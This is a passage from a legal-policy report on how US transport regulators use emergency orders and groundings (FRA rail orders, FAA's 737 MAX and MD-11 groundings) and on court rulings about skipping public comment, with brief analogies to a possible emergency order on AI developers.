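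FRA singled out Metro-North because of its three other serious accidents since May and because FRA suspected that it had not been following safety rules. FRA also noted that other railroads had already programmed their systems to keep trains from speeding at such places. It dealt with the rest of the industry through a safety advisory.

Seventeen months later, in May 2015, an Amtrak train derailed on a curve in Philadelphia, killing eight people. It was going 106 mph where the limit was 50. Amtrak had programmed its system to slow trains approaching the curve from the opposite direction, where the approach speed was higher, but not trains traveling in this one's direction. In that direction the limit fell from 80 mph to 50, so the curve would have met the test that FRA had set for Metro-North.

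An order to all passenger railroads in 2013 might therefore have prevented the crash. A railroad that already enforced its speed limits would have had to do little more than a survey. But FRA would have had to find that the missing protection amounted to an emergency on railroads where it had not yet caused an accident, and FRA knew that at least some of them had dealt with the problem. The connection between the two railroads is also easier to see after the second crash than it was before.

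Even then, FRA addressed its new order, No. 31, to Amtrak alone. Amtrak had to find similar curves on its Northeast Corridor, the line between Washington and Boston, and propose ways to enforce the speed limits there. In June 2015 FRA issued another advisory, recommending that other passenger railroads take similar steps. That December, two years after the Metro-North crash, Congress required a survey and an action plan from all intercity and commuter railroads.

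### Orders about practices that railroads share

FRA took a different approach to hand-operated switches. These let trains move from one track to another, and on lines without signals a crew may have no warning that someone has left a switch in the wrong position. In January 2005 a freight train in Graniteville, South Carolina, ran through such a switch, hit a parked train and punctured a tank car of chlorine. Nine people died. FRA issued an advisory within days, but similar accidents followed that year.

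In October 2005 the Federal Railroad Administration issued Emergency Order No. 24, *Emergency Order Requiring Special Handling, Instruction and Testing of Railroad Operating Rules*. It required railroads to change their operating rules for employees who dispatched trains on lines without signals or used hand-operated main track switches there. Railroads had to instruct and test those employees, and crews had to record the position of the switches they used. The danger came from an ordinary human mistake that could happen on any such line, so closing the line at Graniteville would have done little to prevent it on the others.

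The Federal Railroad Administration (FRA) issued the order without first asking for public comments, but railroads and unions sent informal ones afterwards. In response, *FRA Emergency Order No. 24, Notice No. 2* clarified the requirements and gave railroads more ways to obtain relief. An agency that writes one set of instructions for hundreds of companies will probably get some details wrong, and FRA could correct such errors without withdrawing the order.

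Emergency Order No. 28, in August 2013, followed the derailment at Lac-Mégantic, Quebec, which killed 47 people. A crew had parked a train of crude oil on a slope for the night. Firefighters then put out a fire on the locomotive and shut down its engine, after which the air brakes gradually lost pressure and the train rolled into the town. FRA restricted when railroads could leave such trains unattended. It also required them to have a qualified employee inspect any equipment that emergency responders had been on, under or between before leaving the train unattended again. The inspection rule closely matched what had gone wrong in Quebec, but FRA applied it to American railroads because the same sequence of events could happen on any of them.

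FRA soon had to explain No. 28 in more detail. The rail union SMART, in *FRA issues guidance memorandum on EO 28*, reported that the agency had sent guidance to its Railroad Safety Advisory Committee, whose members include railroads and unions. The order was also on the agenda of an emergency committee meeting on August 29, less than four weeks after FRA issued it.

Accidents involving crude oil continued as railroads carried more of it. The Department of Transportation used its separate hazardous-materials power to issue an emergency order on crude oil shipments, and in April 2015 FRA issued Emergency Order No. 30, which set a 40 mph speed limit in certain highly populated areas. The limit applied to trains with at least 20 loaded tank cars of flammable liquid in a row, or 35 in total, if any of those cars was of an older design. Railroads that never ran such trains had nothing to change,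 although FRA had not exempted them by name.

The Federal Railroad Administration (FRA) issued No. 32 in response to Covid-19 rather than a train accident. Its *Emergency Order Requiring Face Mask Use in Railroad Operations* (2021) required compliance with a mask order from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC). Covid-19 could spread on any railroad, so FRA had no reason to single one out. But its order depended on the CDC's, which a federal court set aside in April 2022.

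The Federal Railroad Administration (FRA) does not always issue an industry-wide order when several railroads make the same mistake. In 2026 it reviewed seven accidents in which crews had failed to run at restricted speed, which means slowly enough to stop within half the distance they can see. It responded with *Safety Advisory 2026-01; Restricted Speed* (2026), in which it reminded railroads to obey the existing rules and made further recommendations. A new order would have added less than in 2005, because federal regulations already covered restricted speed.

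### From emergency order to permanent rule

A railroad can satisfy a single-operator order by fixing its track or trains, but no single company can end a danger that comes from a common practice. FRA has therefore replaced several of its industry-wide orders with ordinary regulations made through notice and comment:

| Order | Issued | FRA proposed a rule | FRA published the final rule |
|---|---|---|---|
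| No. 24, hand-operated switches | October 2005 | October 2006 | February 13, 2008 |
| No. 28, unattended trains | August 2013 | September 2014 | August 6, 2015 |

Both orders governed daily railroad work for about two years before the public rulemaking process finished. FRA took 12 or 13 months to propose each rule. The railroad statute has no counterpart to PHMSA's one-year reassessment, so FRA can decide when to begin a rulemaking.

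This freedom is useful, since lifting No. 24 after a year would have removed the protection before a rule could replace it. But it also weakens the link between an emergency order and an emergency. By 2007 railroads were following No. 24 as they would any other regulation, although FRA had issued it without a public comment period. The later rulemaking let them argue about the content, but they had to comply in the meantime.

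The speed limit in No. 30 became permanent much faster. In May 2015, within weeks of the order, PHMSA published a rule, developed with FRA, on trains carrying large amounts of flammable liquid. The rule included the 40 mph limit for trains with older tank cars in the same urban areas. The government had proposed it the year before, so No. 30 filled a short gap at the end of the rulemaking process.

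Single-operator orders can last even longer than broad ones. In 1990, when the Northwestern Pacific had a different name, FRA barred passengers and limited hazardous cargo on part of its line until the track improved. FRA lifted the order for some sections within four months, but others were still under it when the agency closed the whole line eight years later.

### How many orders of each kind?

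FRA numbers its emergency orders, which makes it possible to count them by scope. A list on its website in November 2008 covered Nos. 21 to 26, and the orders themselves supply most of the rest. No. 34, the SEPTA order, appears to be the latest. The count below runs from No. 20, issued in 1996, to No. 34:

| Scope | Orders | Total |
|---|---|---|
| One railroad | No. 21 (Northwestern Pacific), No. 22 (Oregon Pacific), No. 25 (Toledo, Peoria and Western), No. 29 (Metro-North), No. 31 (Amtrak), No. 33 (Blackwell), No. 34 (SEPTA) | 7 |
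| One product | No. 23 (tank cars with certain bolsters) | 1 |
| The industry, or all railroads that share a characteristic | No. 20 (passenger trains), No. 24 (switches), No. 26 (mobile phones), No. 28 (unattended trains), No. 30 (flammable liquids), No. 32 (masks) | 6 |

The count leaves out Order No. 27. Even if that order was industry-wide, there would only be as many industry-wide orders as single-railroad ones. The count also leaves out orders from before 1996, roughly the first 25 years in which the regulator had the power to issue them.

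In this period FRA issued broad orders almost as often as narrow ones, while PHMSA appears to have issued no industry-wide pipeline orders. FRA has had its power for much longer, and its statute sets less demanding requirements for a broad order. Railroads also share many practices, such as setting switches and parking trains, while the danger from a pipe often depends on its age and surroundings.

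Some of the orders in the table bound only part of the industry. No. 20 applied to commuter and intercity passenger railroads and affected freight railroads, and was meant to protect passengers in the leading cars of trains. FRA defined the group in No. 23 by the identification and pattern numbers on a bolster, a heavy crossbeam that helps support the car on its wheels. The railroad or owner of a tank car could tell from the numbers whether the order applied, but FRA still had to issue a clarifying amendment.

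FRA issued about as many single-railroad orders as industry-wide ones, but the single-railroad orders tended to be more severe. Four of the seven (Nos. 21, 22, 25 and 33) stopped trains on a line or a bridge. None of the six industry-wide orders did; they required railroads to change a procedure, slow trains down or enforce mask-wearing, and let the trains keep running. No. 23 took certain tank cars out of use, but railroads could keep using others. In this period FRA never ordered all railroads to stop, even after an accident that killed 47 people.

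## How does the aviation regulator ground every aircraft of one type?

FAA, the aviation regulator, can stop every US airline from flying a particular type of aircraft, sometimes within days of a single accident. It can do this by issuing an emergency order to the operators, issuing an emergency airworthiness directive, or suspending the type certificate, which is FAA's approval of the design. Under any of these, airlines can keep flying the rest of their fleets.

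### Three ways to ground a type

Congress set a lower threshold for FAA's emergency orders than for FRA's or PHMSA's. Under *49 U.S.C. § 46105* (FindLaw), the head of FAA only has to be "of the opinion" that an emergency related to safety in air commerce exists and requires immediate action. FAA can then issue regulations as well as orders, with or without notice, and Congress exempted both from the APA's usual procedures. But FAA must immediately begin a proceeding about the emergency.

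The FAA decides who must follow an emergency order, and it can include foreign airlines while they are in US territory. The order lasts until the FAA rescinds it or a court sets it aside. The U.S. Code normally requires the FAA to include findings of fact in its orders and to serve those orders on the people affected. But Congress let the FAA issue emergency orders "without regard to this part" of the code, which seems to waive that requirement.

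To issue an airworthiness directive, FAA must find an unsafe condition that is likely to exist or develop in other products of the same design. Many directives let the aircraft keep flying. After an operator found a crack in the pylon of a DC-10 or its close relative the MD-10, for example, FAA required a visual inspection of the same part on all aircraft of those types. (A pylon is the structure that attaches an engine to the wing.)

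In an emergency, FAA can use a directive to prohibit flight. The directive binds owners and operators as soon as they receive it directly from FAA; one example was "effective upon receipt" (FAA, 2025). It binds everyone else only after FAA publishes it in the Federal Register. Because a directive is a rule, FAA has to claim good cause for skipping public comment. Each aircraft's grounding ends when its operator completes the required work.

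The FAA suspends the type certificate, its approval of the design, by an order to the manufacturer, which holds the certificate. Each aircraft also needs its own airworthiness certificate, which depends on the aircraft matching an approved design, so suspending the type certificate grounds every US-registered aircraft of that type. The FAA must ordinarily let the manufacturer respond first, but it can skip this step in an emergency. The manufacturer can appeal to the NTSB, which has sixty days to decide. The suspension ends when the FAA lifts it or the NTSB overturns it.

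Suspending a type certificate does not ground foreign-registered aircraft, because their own governments certify them. When the FAA suspended the DC-10's type certificate in 1979, it had to issue a separate regulation to keep foreign DC-10s out of US airspace. It kept the ban in place after European regulators had cleared their countries' DC-10s to fly. A federal appeals court later held that the continued exclusion violated an international agreement under which countries recognize each other's airworthiness certificates.

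### The 737 MAX order

The FAA grounded the 737 MAX with an emergency order on March 13, 2019. The order, FAA's *Operators of Boeing Company Model 737-8 and Boeing Company Model 737-9 Airplanes* (2019), cites section 46105(c) and the FAA's general power to issue safety orders. It barred US certificated operators from flying the two models anywhere in the world, and barred everyone, including foreign airlines, from flying them in US territory.

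A foreign airline could still fly a MAX between two other countries without breaking FAA's order. Only 74 of the 387 aircraft worldwide were registered in the United States, according to FAA's *Continued Airworthiness Notification to the International Community* (2019). The rest stayed on the ground only because other governments and airlines also acted, many of them before FAA.

FAA made exceptions for some flights:

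- An aircraft already in the air could continue to its soonest planned landing.
- FAA could permit flights without passengers, for example to move an aircraft to a base for storage or repairs.
- It could issue experimental certificates for flights that supported the approval of design changes.

The last exception mattered because FAA and Boeing would need to fly the aircraft to find out whether a fix worked.

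FAA's evidence came from two crashes. A Lion Air 737-8 had crashed in Indonesia in October 2018, killing 189 people, and an Ethiopian Airlines 737-8 had crashed on March 10, 2019, killing 157. Both aircraft crashed within minutes of takeoff. On the day of the order, FAA received new information from the Ethiopian wreckage about the aircraft's configuration just after takeoff. Together with refined satellite data on the flight path, this information indicated "some similarities" between the accidents.

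FAA found only that the similarities between the crashes called for further investigation of "the possibility of a shared cause", and did not claim to know what had caused either one. Its evidence about the 737-9 was even less direct, since both crashed aircraft were 737-8s. FAA included the 737-9 because the two models had nearly identical design features.

One day before the order, and two days after the Ethiopian crash, FAA's acting head, Daniel Elwell, said the agency's review gave "no basis to order grounding the aircraft", according to The Regulatory Review's *The Grounding of the Boeing 737 MAX*. By then the European Union, China, Australia and the United Kingdom, among others, had banned the aircraft or were about to. On March 13 President Trump also called for an emergency order, and FAA issued one. FAA attributed the reversal to the new evidence, but it was also under heavy pressure,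 and the timing does not show which mattered more.

An airline that flew a MAX despite the order could lose its operating certificate. Pilots faced fines of up to $1,466 a flight or action against their licenses. Anyone with a substantial interest in the order could petition a federal court of appeals within sixty days. The order offered no hearing at the FAA and no equivalent of the thirty-day limits in pipeline and railroad law.

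FAA called the document an order throughout, but the Federal Register printed it under "Rules and Regulations". The heading does not determine the document's legal status, which could matter if an airline argued that FAA had made a rule.

### Twenty months to return

The order had no end date. FAA promised to rescind or modify it once the prohibition was no longer needed to address the emergency, and repeatedly declined to predict when that would be. According to its updates, collected in FAA (2021), FAA and Boeing tested proposed changes to the automated flight control system over three days of flights in mid-2020. In August, FAA sent a proposed airworthiness directive for publication, with 45 days for public comment. Regulators from the United States, Canada, Brazil and the European Union then spent nine days evaluating pilot training.

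FAA's approach to this proceeding is open to criticism. Congress required it to begin one immediately, but FAA wrote in the order that it "intends to initiate a proceeding, as appropriate". It then took almost seventeen months to propose the directive. FAA could argue that its technical review counted as a proceeding, since Congress did not define the word in the emergency provision. If that is right, FAA has wide freedom to decide how long the public must wait to comment.

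FAA rescinded the order on November 18, 2020, and issued the final directive the same day. Before returning to passenger service, each aircraft needed the required design changes, and those in storage needed maintenance. FAA also had to approve every US airline's revised pilot training program. These conditions replaced the general ban, and airlines could meet them at their own pace.

The FAA also took over issuing airworthiness certificates for new MAX aircraft, which it had previously let Boeing do. In September 2025, it let Boeing resume issuing them for some 737 MAX and 787 aircraft, with Boeing and the FAA alternating weeks (FAA, 2026). After finding comparable results for eight months, the FAA decided to return the responsibility to Boeing from July 20, 2026. This restriction on one company outlasted the order grounding every MAX by more than five years.

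### Five decades of groundings

FAA has used all three instruments since 1979, and most recently has relied on emergency directives:

| Aircraft | Instrument | Trigger | Aircraft covered | Time until FAA allowed a return | Condition for return |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DC-10, June 1979 | Type certificate suspension | Engine and pylon separated at takeoff | About 140 in the US | 37 days | FAA satisfied with the design; inspections and maintenance |
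| 787, January 2013 | Emergency directive | Two battery failures | 6 in the US | Just over three months | Modified battery system |
| 737 MAX, March 2019 | Emergency order | Similarities between two crashes | 74 US-registered, 387 worldwide | 20 months | Design changes, pilot training and maintenance |
| 737-9 with door plugs, January 2024 | Emergency directive | A panel blew out in flight | About 171 worldwide | 18 days | Inspection and any necessary repairs |
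| MD-11, November 2025 | Emergency directive | Engine and pylon separated at takeoff | 109 US-registered | Six months | New bearing and more inspections |
| DC-10 and MD-10, November 2025 | Emergency directive | Pylon design similar to the MD-11's | 58 US-registered | Unclear in late 2026 | Inspection and correction by an FAA-approved method |

The length of a grounding depended on the work needed before the aircraft could fly again, not on how many aircraft were grounded. The 787 grounding covered only six US aircraft but lasted more than three months, because Boeing had to redesign the battery system. In 2024 the FAA needed only to know that a panel was properly fastened, which mechanics could check on each aircraft.

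FAA has also let aircraft return to service before anyone fully understood the original failure. Its 2013 directive required 787 operators to show that the batteries were safe. Boeing changed the battery and enclosed it so that a fire could not spread, and FAA accepted this before investigators had established why the two batteries had failed.

The 1979 grounding of the DC-10 was broader than the problem behind it. In May of that year an American Airlines DC-10 lost an engine on takeoff from Chicago and crashed, killing 273 people. Investigators traced the damage to American's maintenance method, in which mechanics used a forklift to remove the engine and pylon as a single unit. The grounding also applied to airlines that had never used this method. The NTSB later found that the pylon's vulnerability to maintenance damage had contributed to the accident. The Regulatory Review is therefore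 too generous to the design when it says that the FAA lifted the grounding once investigators had made clear that the design was not at fault.

### The MD-11 and the DC-10 again

Forty-six years later, an MD-11, a model descended from the DC-10, lost an engine in much the same way. The left engine and pylon of the UPS aircraft separated as it took off from Louisville, Kentucky, on November 4, 2025, and the crash killed 15 people, including three pilots. Broderick's *MD-11 Fleet Grounded While UPS Probe Continues* reported that Boeing, which had taken over the original manufacturer, recommended that operators ground the fleet. The FAA made the grounding mandatory on November 8.

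FAA's *Airworthiness Directives; The Boeing Company Airplanes* (2025) required operators to use an FAA-approved inspection and repair method. FAA wrote that the cause of the engine's separation from an MD-11 was still under investigation. It treated the separation itself as the unsafe condition, so it could decide that other MD-11s could also lose an engine without knowing why this one had.

Six days later FAA replaced the directive with one that also covered the DC-10 and MD-10. It added them because their engine and pylon structures were similar to the MD-11's, not because of any recent accident involving them. This raised the number of US-registered aircraft covered from 109 to 167, but most of the added aircraft were already idle. Flightradar24's *FAA expands emergency airworthiness directive to DC-10s* counted only eight that had flown in the previous month.

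These directives were stricter than the 737 MAX order in that they ruled out special flight permits unless the FAA approved them through a separate procedure. An operator therefore could not count on flying an aircraft to a repair base. FedEx removed pylons from grounded aircraft around the world and shipped the pylons to Indianapolis and Memphis for repair, according to FreightWaves' *More FedEx MD-11 cargo jets return to service, others are retired*.

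According to AVweb's *Lawmaker Calls on FAA To Permanently Ground MD-11*, the NTSB reported in January 2026 that a bearing in the pylon mount had fractured after fatigue cracks developed around a groove in its design. In 2011 Boeing had documented four earlier failures of the part on three aircraft but concluded that they did not threaten safe flight. Boeing now proposed replacing the bearing and inspecting the engine mounts more often.

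In an April letter, Representative McGarvey (2026), a Kentucky Democrat, urged FAA to ground the MD-11 permanently by emergency directive. But Jeff Guzzetti, a former FAA and NTSB investigator, told the Associated Press that he was surprised the MD-11's return to service had taken so long (WTOP News, *The MD-11 cargo planes like the one in last fall’s deadly UPS*, 2026). FAA approved Boeing's procedure in May, about two weeks after the letter, and FedEx resumed flights on May 10.

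The FAA's approval let operators start returning aircraft to service one by one. Airlines had to replace a structural component before each MD-11 could fly, according to FreightWaves' *FAA clears grounded MD-11s for return to service*. Seven weeks later, FedEx had only four back in service, and Western Global, a smaller cargo airline, had two. By September 30, FedEx had returned most of its 29 MD-11s to service, and it plans to retire them by 2032, according to BNN Bloomberg's *FedEx orders 16 Boeing cargo jets ahead of MD-11 retirement* (2026). One of FedEx's MD-11s overran a runway in Miami in late November. The NTSB is investigating, and nothing reported so far connects that accident to the pylons.

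The status of the DC-10s is less clear. *Retired KC-10 Returns to Flight* (Ryan, 2026) reports that a former Air Force KC-10, a tanker version of the DC-10 that the directive names, flew out of an Arizona storage yard under civilian ownership in October 2026. But the FAA could have allowed a single flight by special permit, so the flight does not prove that the FAA has cleared DC-10s for normal use.

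The FAA used the same approach that month for the Elixir, a two-seat training aircraft, after a fatal crash in France. It prohibited further operation until it approved procedures for modifying and inspecting the aircraft, according to *FAA Grounds Elixir Trainers* (Daleo, 2026).

### What a product-wide order achieves

The FAA can ground an aircraft type without finding fault with any airline, which was useful in the MD-11 case because UPS's conduct was in question. The NTSB was examining how UPS had applied the inspection instructions Boeing sent out in 2011, according to Transport Topics' *FAA Ends MD-11 Grounding After Boeing Review*. If the FAA had treated the crash as a UPS maintenance problem, it would have needed evidence against UPS, and FedEx could have kept flying aircraft with the same kind of bearing.

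A problem found in one aircraft is likely to exist in others of its type because manufacturers build them all to the same approved design. FRA had less reason to assume in 2013 that American railroads might repeat a mistake made in Quebec, since railroads can park their trains differently.

Competing airlines also have to stop flying the aircraft at the same time, so none can gain business by taking a risk its rivals have given up. The cost can still fall unevenly. MD-11s made up about 9% of UPS's fleet and 4% of FedEx's, and cargo airlines without any lost nothing. UPS retired its MD-11s, and FedEx paid to repair its own.

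Both companies could keep delivering packages with other aircraft. This makes it easier for the FAA to act on incomplete evidence, because a mistaken grounding removes some capacity without shutting down the industry. The 737 MAX order would have been much harder to justify if airlines had owned no other aircraft.

The main difficulty for airlines is that they often cannot end a grounding themselves. A pipeline company can replace its own suspect pipe, but airlines could not redesign the 737 MAX's flight controls, so even the most careful airline had to wait for Boeing and the FAA. The MD-11 directive let operators ask the FAA to approve an alternative method of compliance, but FedEx still waited for Boeing's procedure.

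### Grounding only the aircraft with door plugs

FAA can also define a product more narrowly than a model. On January 5, 2024, a door plug blew out of an Alaska Airlines 737-9 shortly after takeoff from Portland, Oregon. A door plug is a panel that fills the opening for an emergency exit that airlines need only if they install more seats. The next day, FAA issued an emergency directive that prohibited 737-9s with these plugs from flying until operators had inspected them and made any necessary corrections.

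The directive covered about 171 aircraft worldwide and left out 737-9s that had a working exit door in place of the plug. Europe's aviation regulator announced that no airline in its member states flew the affected version, so European 737-9s could stay in service. The exclusion made little difference to US airlines, because Alaska and United, the only two that flew the 737-9, had plugs on all of theirs.

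FAA based the grounding on both the door plug and the aircraft model. The older 737-900ER has a door plug of the same design, but FAA only recommended that airlines inspect the plug. That model had flown more than 11 million hours without a similar failure, which was some evidence that the design alone was not the problem.

That choice looks reasonable in hindsight. In February 2024 the NTSB reported evidence that four bolts meant to hold the plug in place had been missing when the aircraft left Boeing's factory. The danger came from how workers had assembled that aircraft, so nobody could tell from a list of models which others were affected. The FAA reviewed data from inspections of 40 aircraft before approving the final inspection method on January 24, and airlines could then return each aircraft to service once it passed.

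The evidence also suggested a problem at Boeing. On the day it approved the inspections, the FAA announced that it would not let Boeing expand production of the 737 MAX. Airlines could return their grounded aircraft to service by inspecting them, but only Boeing could correct the way it built new ones.

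## Can an order to a whole industry be struck down as a rule made without public comment?

A court can strike down an industry-wide order if the agency skipped public comment without good cause or permission from Congress. An order that binds everyone in an industry and governs their future conduct looks like a rule, whatever the agency calls it, and rules normally need public comment.

The Transportation Security Administration (TSA) lost a case on this ground in August 2025. TSA approves a security program for each airport and can amend it after giving the operator a chance to comment. In October 2020 it used this procedure to propose the same amendment to airport programs across the country. Airports would have to conduct random physical checks on workers entering secured areas and buy equipment to detect explosives. TSA heard from 170 airport operators, nearly all of them critical, but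 did not invite comments from the public. It adopted the amendment in April 2023 with few changes.

In *City of Billings v. Transportation Security Administration* (2025), the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, held that the amendment was a legislative rule, meaning one that creates new binding duties. TSA argued that it had followed its own regulation and that the public would have had little to add. The court replied that an agency cannot use its own regulation to escape the Administrative Procedure Act (APA), and that the workers facing searches might have had something useful to say.

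The court objected to TSA's "across-the-board" use of the procedure, but left open whether TSA could still use it to adjust a particular airport's program. A procedure that is lawful for one operator may therefore be unlawful for a whole industry. But TSA had taken two and a half years over the amendment and had not claimed good cause. An agency that acted within days of a disaster would have a better excuse for skipping public comment.

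### Who is owed an individual hearing?

A company might also argue that constitutional due process entitles it to its own hearing. Three Supreme Court cases make this argument hard to win when an order binds a whole industry.

In *Londoner v. Denver* (1908), the city had paved a street and charged the cost to the owners of nearby land. The owners could object in writing, but the city council fixed each owner's share without holding a hearing. The Court held that the owners were entitled to argue their case and present evidence, however informally.

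Seven years later, the Court required no hearing in *Bi-Metallic Investment Co. v. State Board of Equalization* (1915), where Colorado officials had raised the valuation of all taxable property in Denver by 40%. Justice Holmes wrote that when a rule applies to more than a few people, it is impractical to give each of them a direct voice. He distinguished *Londoner* as a case about a small number of people "exceptionally affected, in each case upon individual grounds".

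In *United States v. Florida East Coast Railway* (1973), the Supreme Court upheld the charges that railroads paid for using one another's freight cars. The Interstate Commerce Commission, then the railroads' economic regulator, had raised the charges to relieve a shortage of cars. It let railroads object in writing but refused them an oral hearing. The charges applied to railroads generally, and the Commission had not singled out any railroad for its particular circumstances.

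In the earlier example of forty companies with pipe from one manufacturer, PHMSA could use these cases to argue that it made a general judgment about the pipe and owed no company an individual hearing beforehand. But a general judgment about future conduct also makes a command look like a rule, so a company could use the same cases to respond that PHMSA should have asked for public comment.

The cases are harder to apply to a general order that binds very few companies. An order to all AI developers above a high compute threshold might cover only a handful. The government would say that it had applied one criterion to everyone, as in *Bi-Metallic*. A developer might say that officials knew which companies the threshold would catch and had judged each one individually. Holmes mentioned both the small number of people and the individual grounds, but did not settle what happens when a case has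 only one of these features.

### What counts as good cause?

An agency that makes a rule without public comment can defend it by showing good cause. In an emergency, it usually argues that people could be hurt while it waits for comments, or that advance warning would cause harm.

Courts have accepted the first argument in some serious cases. In *Jifry v. FAA* (2004), the D.C. Circuit found good cause for rules that let FAA take away the certificates of pilots TSA considered security threats. In *Biden v. Missouri* (2022), the Supreme Court allowed the government to enforce a vaccination rule for staff at health facilities that receive Medicare or Medicaid money. The government had found that having the rule in force before winter would reduce infections and deaths, and the majority accepted this as good cause.

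The Federal Motor Carrier Safety Administration (FMCSA), which regulates trucks and buses, had less success in 2025. That September it issued a rule sharply restricting the commercial licenses that states could give to "non-domiciled" drivers, people who live in the United States but have their permanent home abroad. Under the rule, they could generally get a license only with one of three kinds of visa. FMCSA made the rule effective at once and invited comments afterwards.

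In November 2025, the D.C. Circuit suspended FMCSA's rule on non-domiciled commercial drivers in *Rivera Lujan v. Federal Motor Carrier Safety Administration*. Two of the three judges thought the agency was unlikely to prove that it had good cause to skip public comment. FMCSA had cited public safety, but conceded that it lacked sufficient evidence of a measurable relationship between a driver's home country and safety. Non-domiciled drivers held about 5% of commercial licenses. FMCSA had listed five fatal crashes involving them in 2025, about 0.2% of the estimated 2,399 fatal crashes involving large trucks and buses.

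The majority's comparison may understate the true share, because FMCSA had written that there were "at least" five such crashes, as Judge Henderson pointed out in dissent. But it was FMCSA's job to supply the evidence, and it had not shown that the drivers it excluded were more dangerous than those who would replace them.

Henderson thought FMCSA had good cause for a different reason. If it had proposed the rule first, drivers might have rushed to get licenses before it took effect. FMCSA said that after it announced a new training requirement in 2021, the number of licenses rose and nearly doubled in the month before the deadline. The majority did not address this argument in its order, although the D.C. Circuit had accepted similar ones in earlier cases. A government that invited comments on a proposed AI halt would run a similar risk, because developers could hurry to finish training before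 the halt began.

FMCSA had also not consulted the states, though Congress required it to. It had said that consultation was impracticable and that the rule would cost the states little, but Congress had made no exception for either reason. PHMSA has more freedom before issuing a pipeline emergency order, because Congress told it to consult only as it considers appropriate.

The ruling was an early prediction about who would win the case. FMCSA published a final version of the rule on February 13, 2026, and opponents challenged that too. The court then put the case about the emergency rule on hold (Congressional Hispanic Caucus brief, 2026). FMCSA took less than five months to go from the emergency rule to the final one, which makes it harder to argue that comments would have taken too long, though it does not answer the concern about a rush for licenses.

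### When Congress waives public comment

TSA won a case about railroads the day before it lost the airport case. The railroad case concerned a security directive, an order on cybersecurity that TSA had issued in October 2022 and renewed every year without public comment. It required certain railroads to separate parts of their computer networks, monitor them continuously and install security updates promptly. In a later proposal for permanent rules, TSA estimated that a similar program would cost the freight railroads about $100 million a year.

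Two companies in the CN railroad group sued TSA in the Seventh Circuit, the federal appeals court based in Chicago. In *Grand Trunk Corporation v. Transportation Security Administration* (2025), they argued that an emergency is a sudden event such as a fire or flood, not a constant threat of cyberattack. According to Railway Age's *ASLRRA, AAR File Amicus Brief in Support of Railroads Suit Against TSA*, two railroad associations supported them, arguing that TSA had not shown that emergency circumstances justified continuously renewing the directive.

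The court ruled for TSA because of the wording of TSA's statute. If the head of TSA decides that protecting transport security requires immediate action, TSA must issue the regulation or directive without notice or comment. This applies "notwithstanding any other provision of law", including the APA. The court also concluded that an emergency can be ongoing, noting that presidents had kept some national emergencies in force for more than 25 years.

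The judges also relied on other facts about the directives:

- TSA used recent intelligence when it revised them, and did not depend on the evidence from 2022.
- The directives covered only higher-risk railroads and those that the military needs, not the whole industry.
- A board of officials from several departments had repeatedly ratified them. Without the board's approval, a directive lapses after 90 days.
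- TSA had begun an ordinary rulemaking and had already collected public comments on it.

The court was unusually willing to trust the agency because the case involved national security, where judges traditionally defer to the government. FRA or PHMSA might not get the same deference for an order about rail switches or pipelines. The decision also shows how long an emergency power can replace ordinary rulemaking. Nearly three years after the October 2022 directive, TSA had still not made a permanent rule.

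Congress gave the transport safety regulators weaker protection against this objection than it gave TSA. FAA's protection comes closest, because Congress exempted its emergency orders and regulations from the APA's usual procedures. That should protect the 737 MAX order even though the Federal Register printed it under "Rules and Regulations". Congress provided for review of FRA's emergency orders under the APA section on formal adjudication, which suggests that it thought of them as orders rather than rules, even when they bind every railroad.

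The pipeline statute is less clear. Congress let the Pipeline and Hazardous Materials Safety Administration (PHMSA) issue an emergency order "without prior notice or an opportunity for a hearing", but did not mention public comment. It also added a savings clause that bars anyone from interpreting the emergency power as changing the government's obligations under the APA or limiting when the APA applies. When the gas pipeline association asked PHMSA to copy the clause into its regulations, the agency replied that the clause was "self-executing" and applied anyway.

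Each side could use the clause. PHMSA could argue that Congress was keeping two powers separate, one to issue emergency orders and one to make rules, and that the APA's rulemaking procedure applies only to the second. PHMSA has accepted that it may not use an emergency order as a substitute for rulemaking, which follows from that view. A company could argue that the clause keeps the APA fully in force, so an order that is really a rule still needs public comment. It could add that, under the APA, a later statute overrides these procedures only if it does so expressly.

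PHMSA has the better argument when an order is short and aimed at a specific danger. Congress created the power so that PHMSA could bind many operators quickly, and the power would achieve little if every order needed public comment first. The company's argument gets stronger the longer an order lasts, so PHMSA's promise to reassess any order in force for more than a year also helps the agency in court.

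PHMSA could also include in the order a finding that it had good cause to skip public comment. Much the same evidence that shows an imminent hazard would show that waiting for comments was impracticable.

### Two mask orders

In early 2021 two federal agencies required travelers to wear masks, and courts ruled differently on their orders. TSA issued directives for airports, aircraft, buses and trains. The order from CDC, the public health agency, covered much the same places and was the one FRA enforced on railroads.

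Jonathan Corbett, a lawyer and frequent flyer, challenged TSA's directives, arguing that its security powers covered violence and crime but not disease. The D.C. Circuit ruled against him in *Corbett v. Transportation Security Administration* (2021), finding that Congress had given TSA broad authority over threats to transportation, and further powers once the Secretary of Homeland Security had declared a national emergency. The Supreme Court let the ruling stand in October 2022, according to Bloomberg Law's *Supreme Court Leaves Intact Ruling That Let TSA Require Masks* (2022).

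Corbett did not argue that TSA should have asked for public comment, so the court did not have to decide that question. In a later mask case, the D.C. Circuit (2023) treated the ruling as having affirmed TSA's authority to issue the directives without notice and comment. That goes further than the 2021 opinion, in which the judges discussed only what TSA could require, not the procedure it had to follow.

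CDC declared that its mask order was not a rule under the APA, and it also found that waiting for public comments would be impracticable and bad for public health. A federal judge in the Middle District of Florida struck down the order in *Health Freedom Defense Fund, Inc. v. Biden* (2022). She held that CDC lacked the statutory authority to require masks and had broken the APA's rulemaking procedure. She wrote that CDC had "improperly invoked the good cause exception" (quoted in Daily Citizen, *Travelers Breathe Sigh of Relief; Federal Judge Strikes Down CDC Mask Mandate*).

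Another court found the opposite about the same order. A memo by the Network for Public Health Law (2022) quotes the court as saying it was not sure what would be urgent enough for good cause if the pandemic was not.

The appeal never settled the disagreement. CDC had tied its order to the public health emergency, which ended in May 2023. The following month, the Eleventh Circuit dismissed the case, *Health Freedom Defense Fund v. President of the United States* (2023), because there was no longer an order to uphold or cancel. It also canceled the Tampa judge's ruling, as courts ordinarily do when this happens. Law360's *11th Circuit challenge to expired COVID-19 air travel restrictions is moot* (2024) reports that the same court later canceled a Florida ruling in CDC's favor for the same reason.

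Therefore, neither decision is binding precedent on whether CDC had good cause. The same could easily happen with other emergency orders, since an agency may lift one before an appeals court can decide whether it was lawful.

### Old statutes and very broad commands

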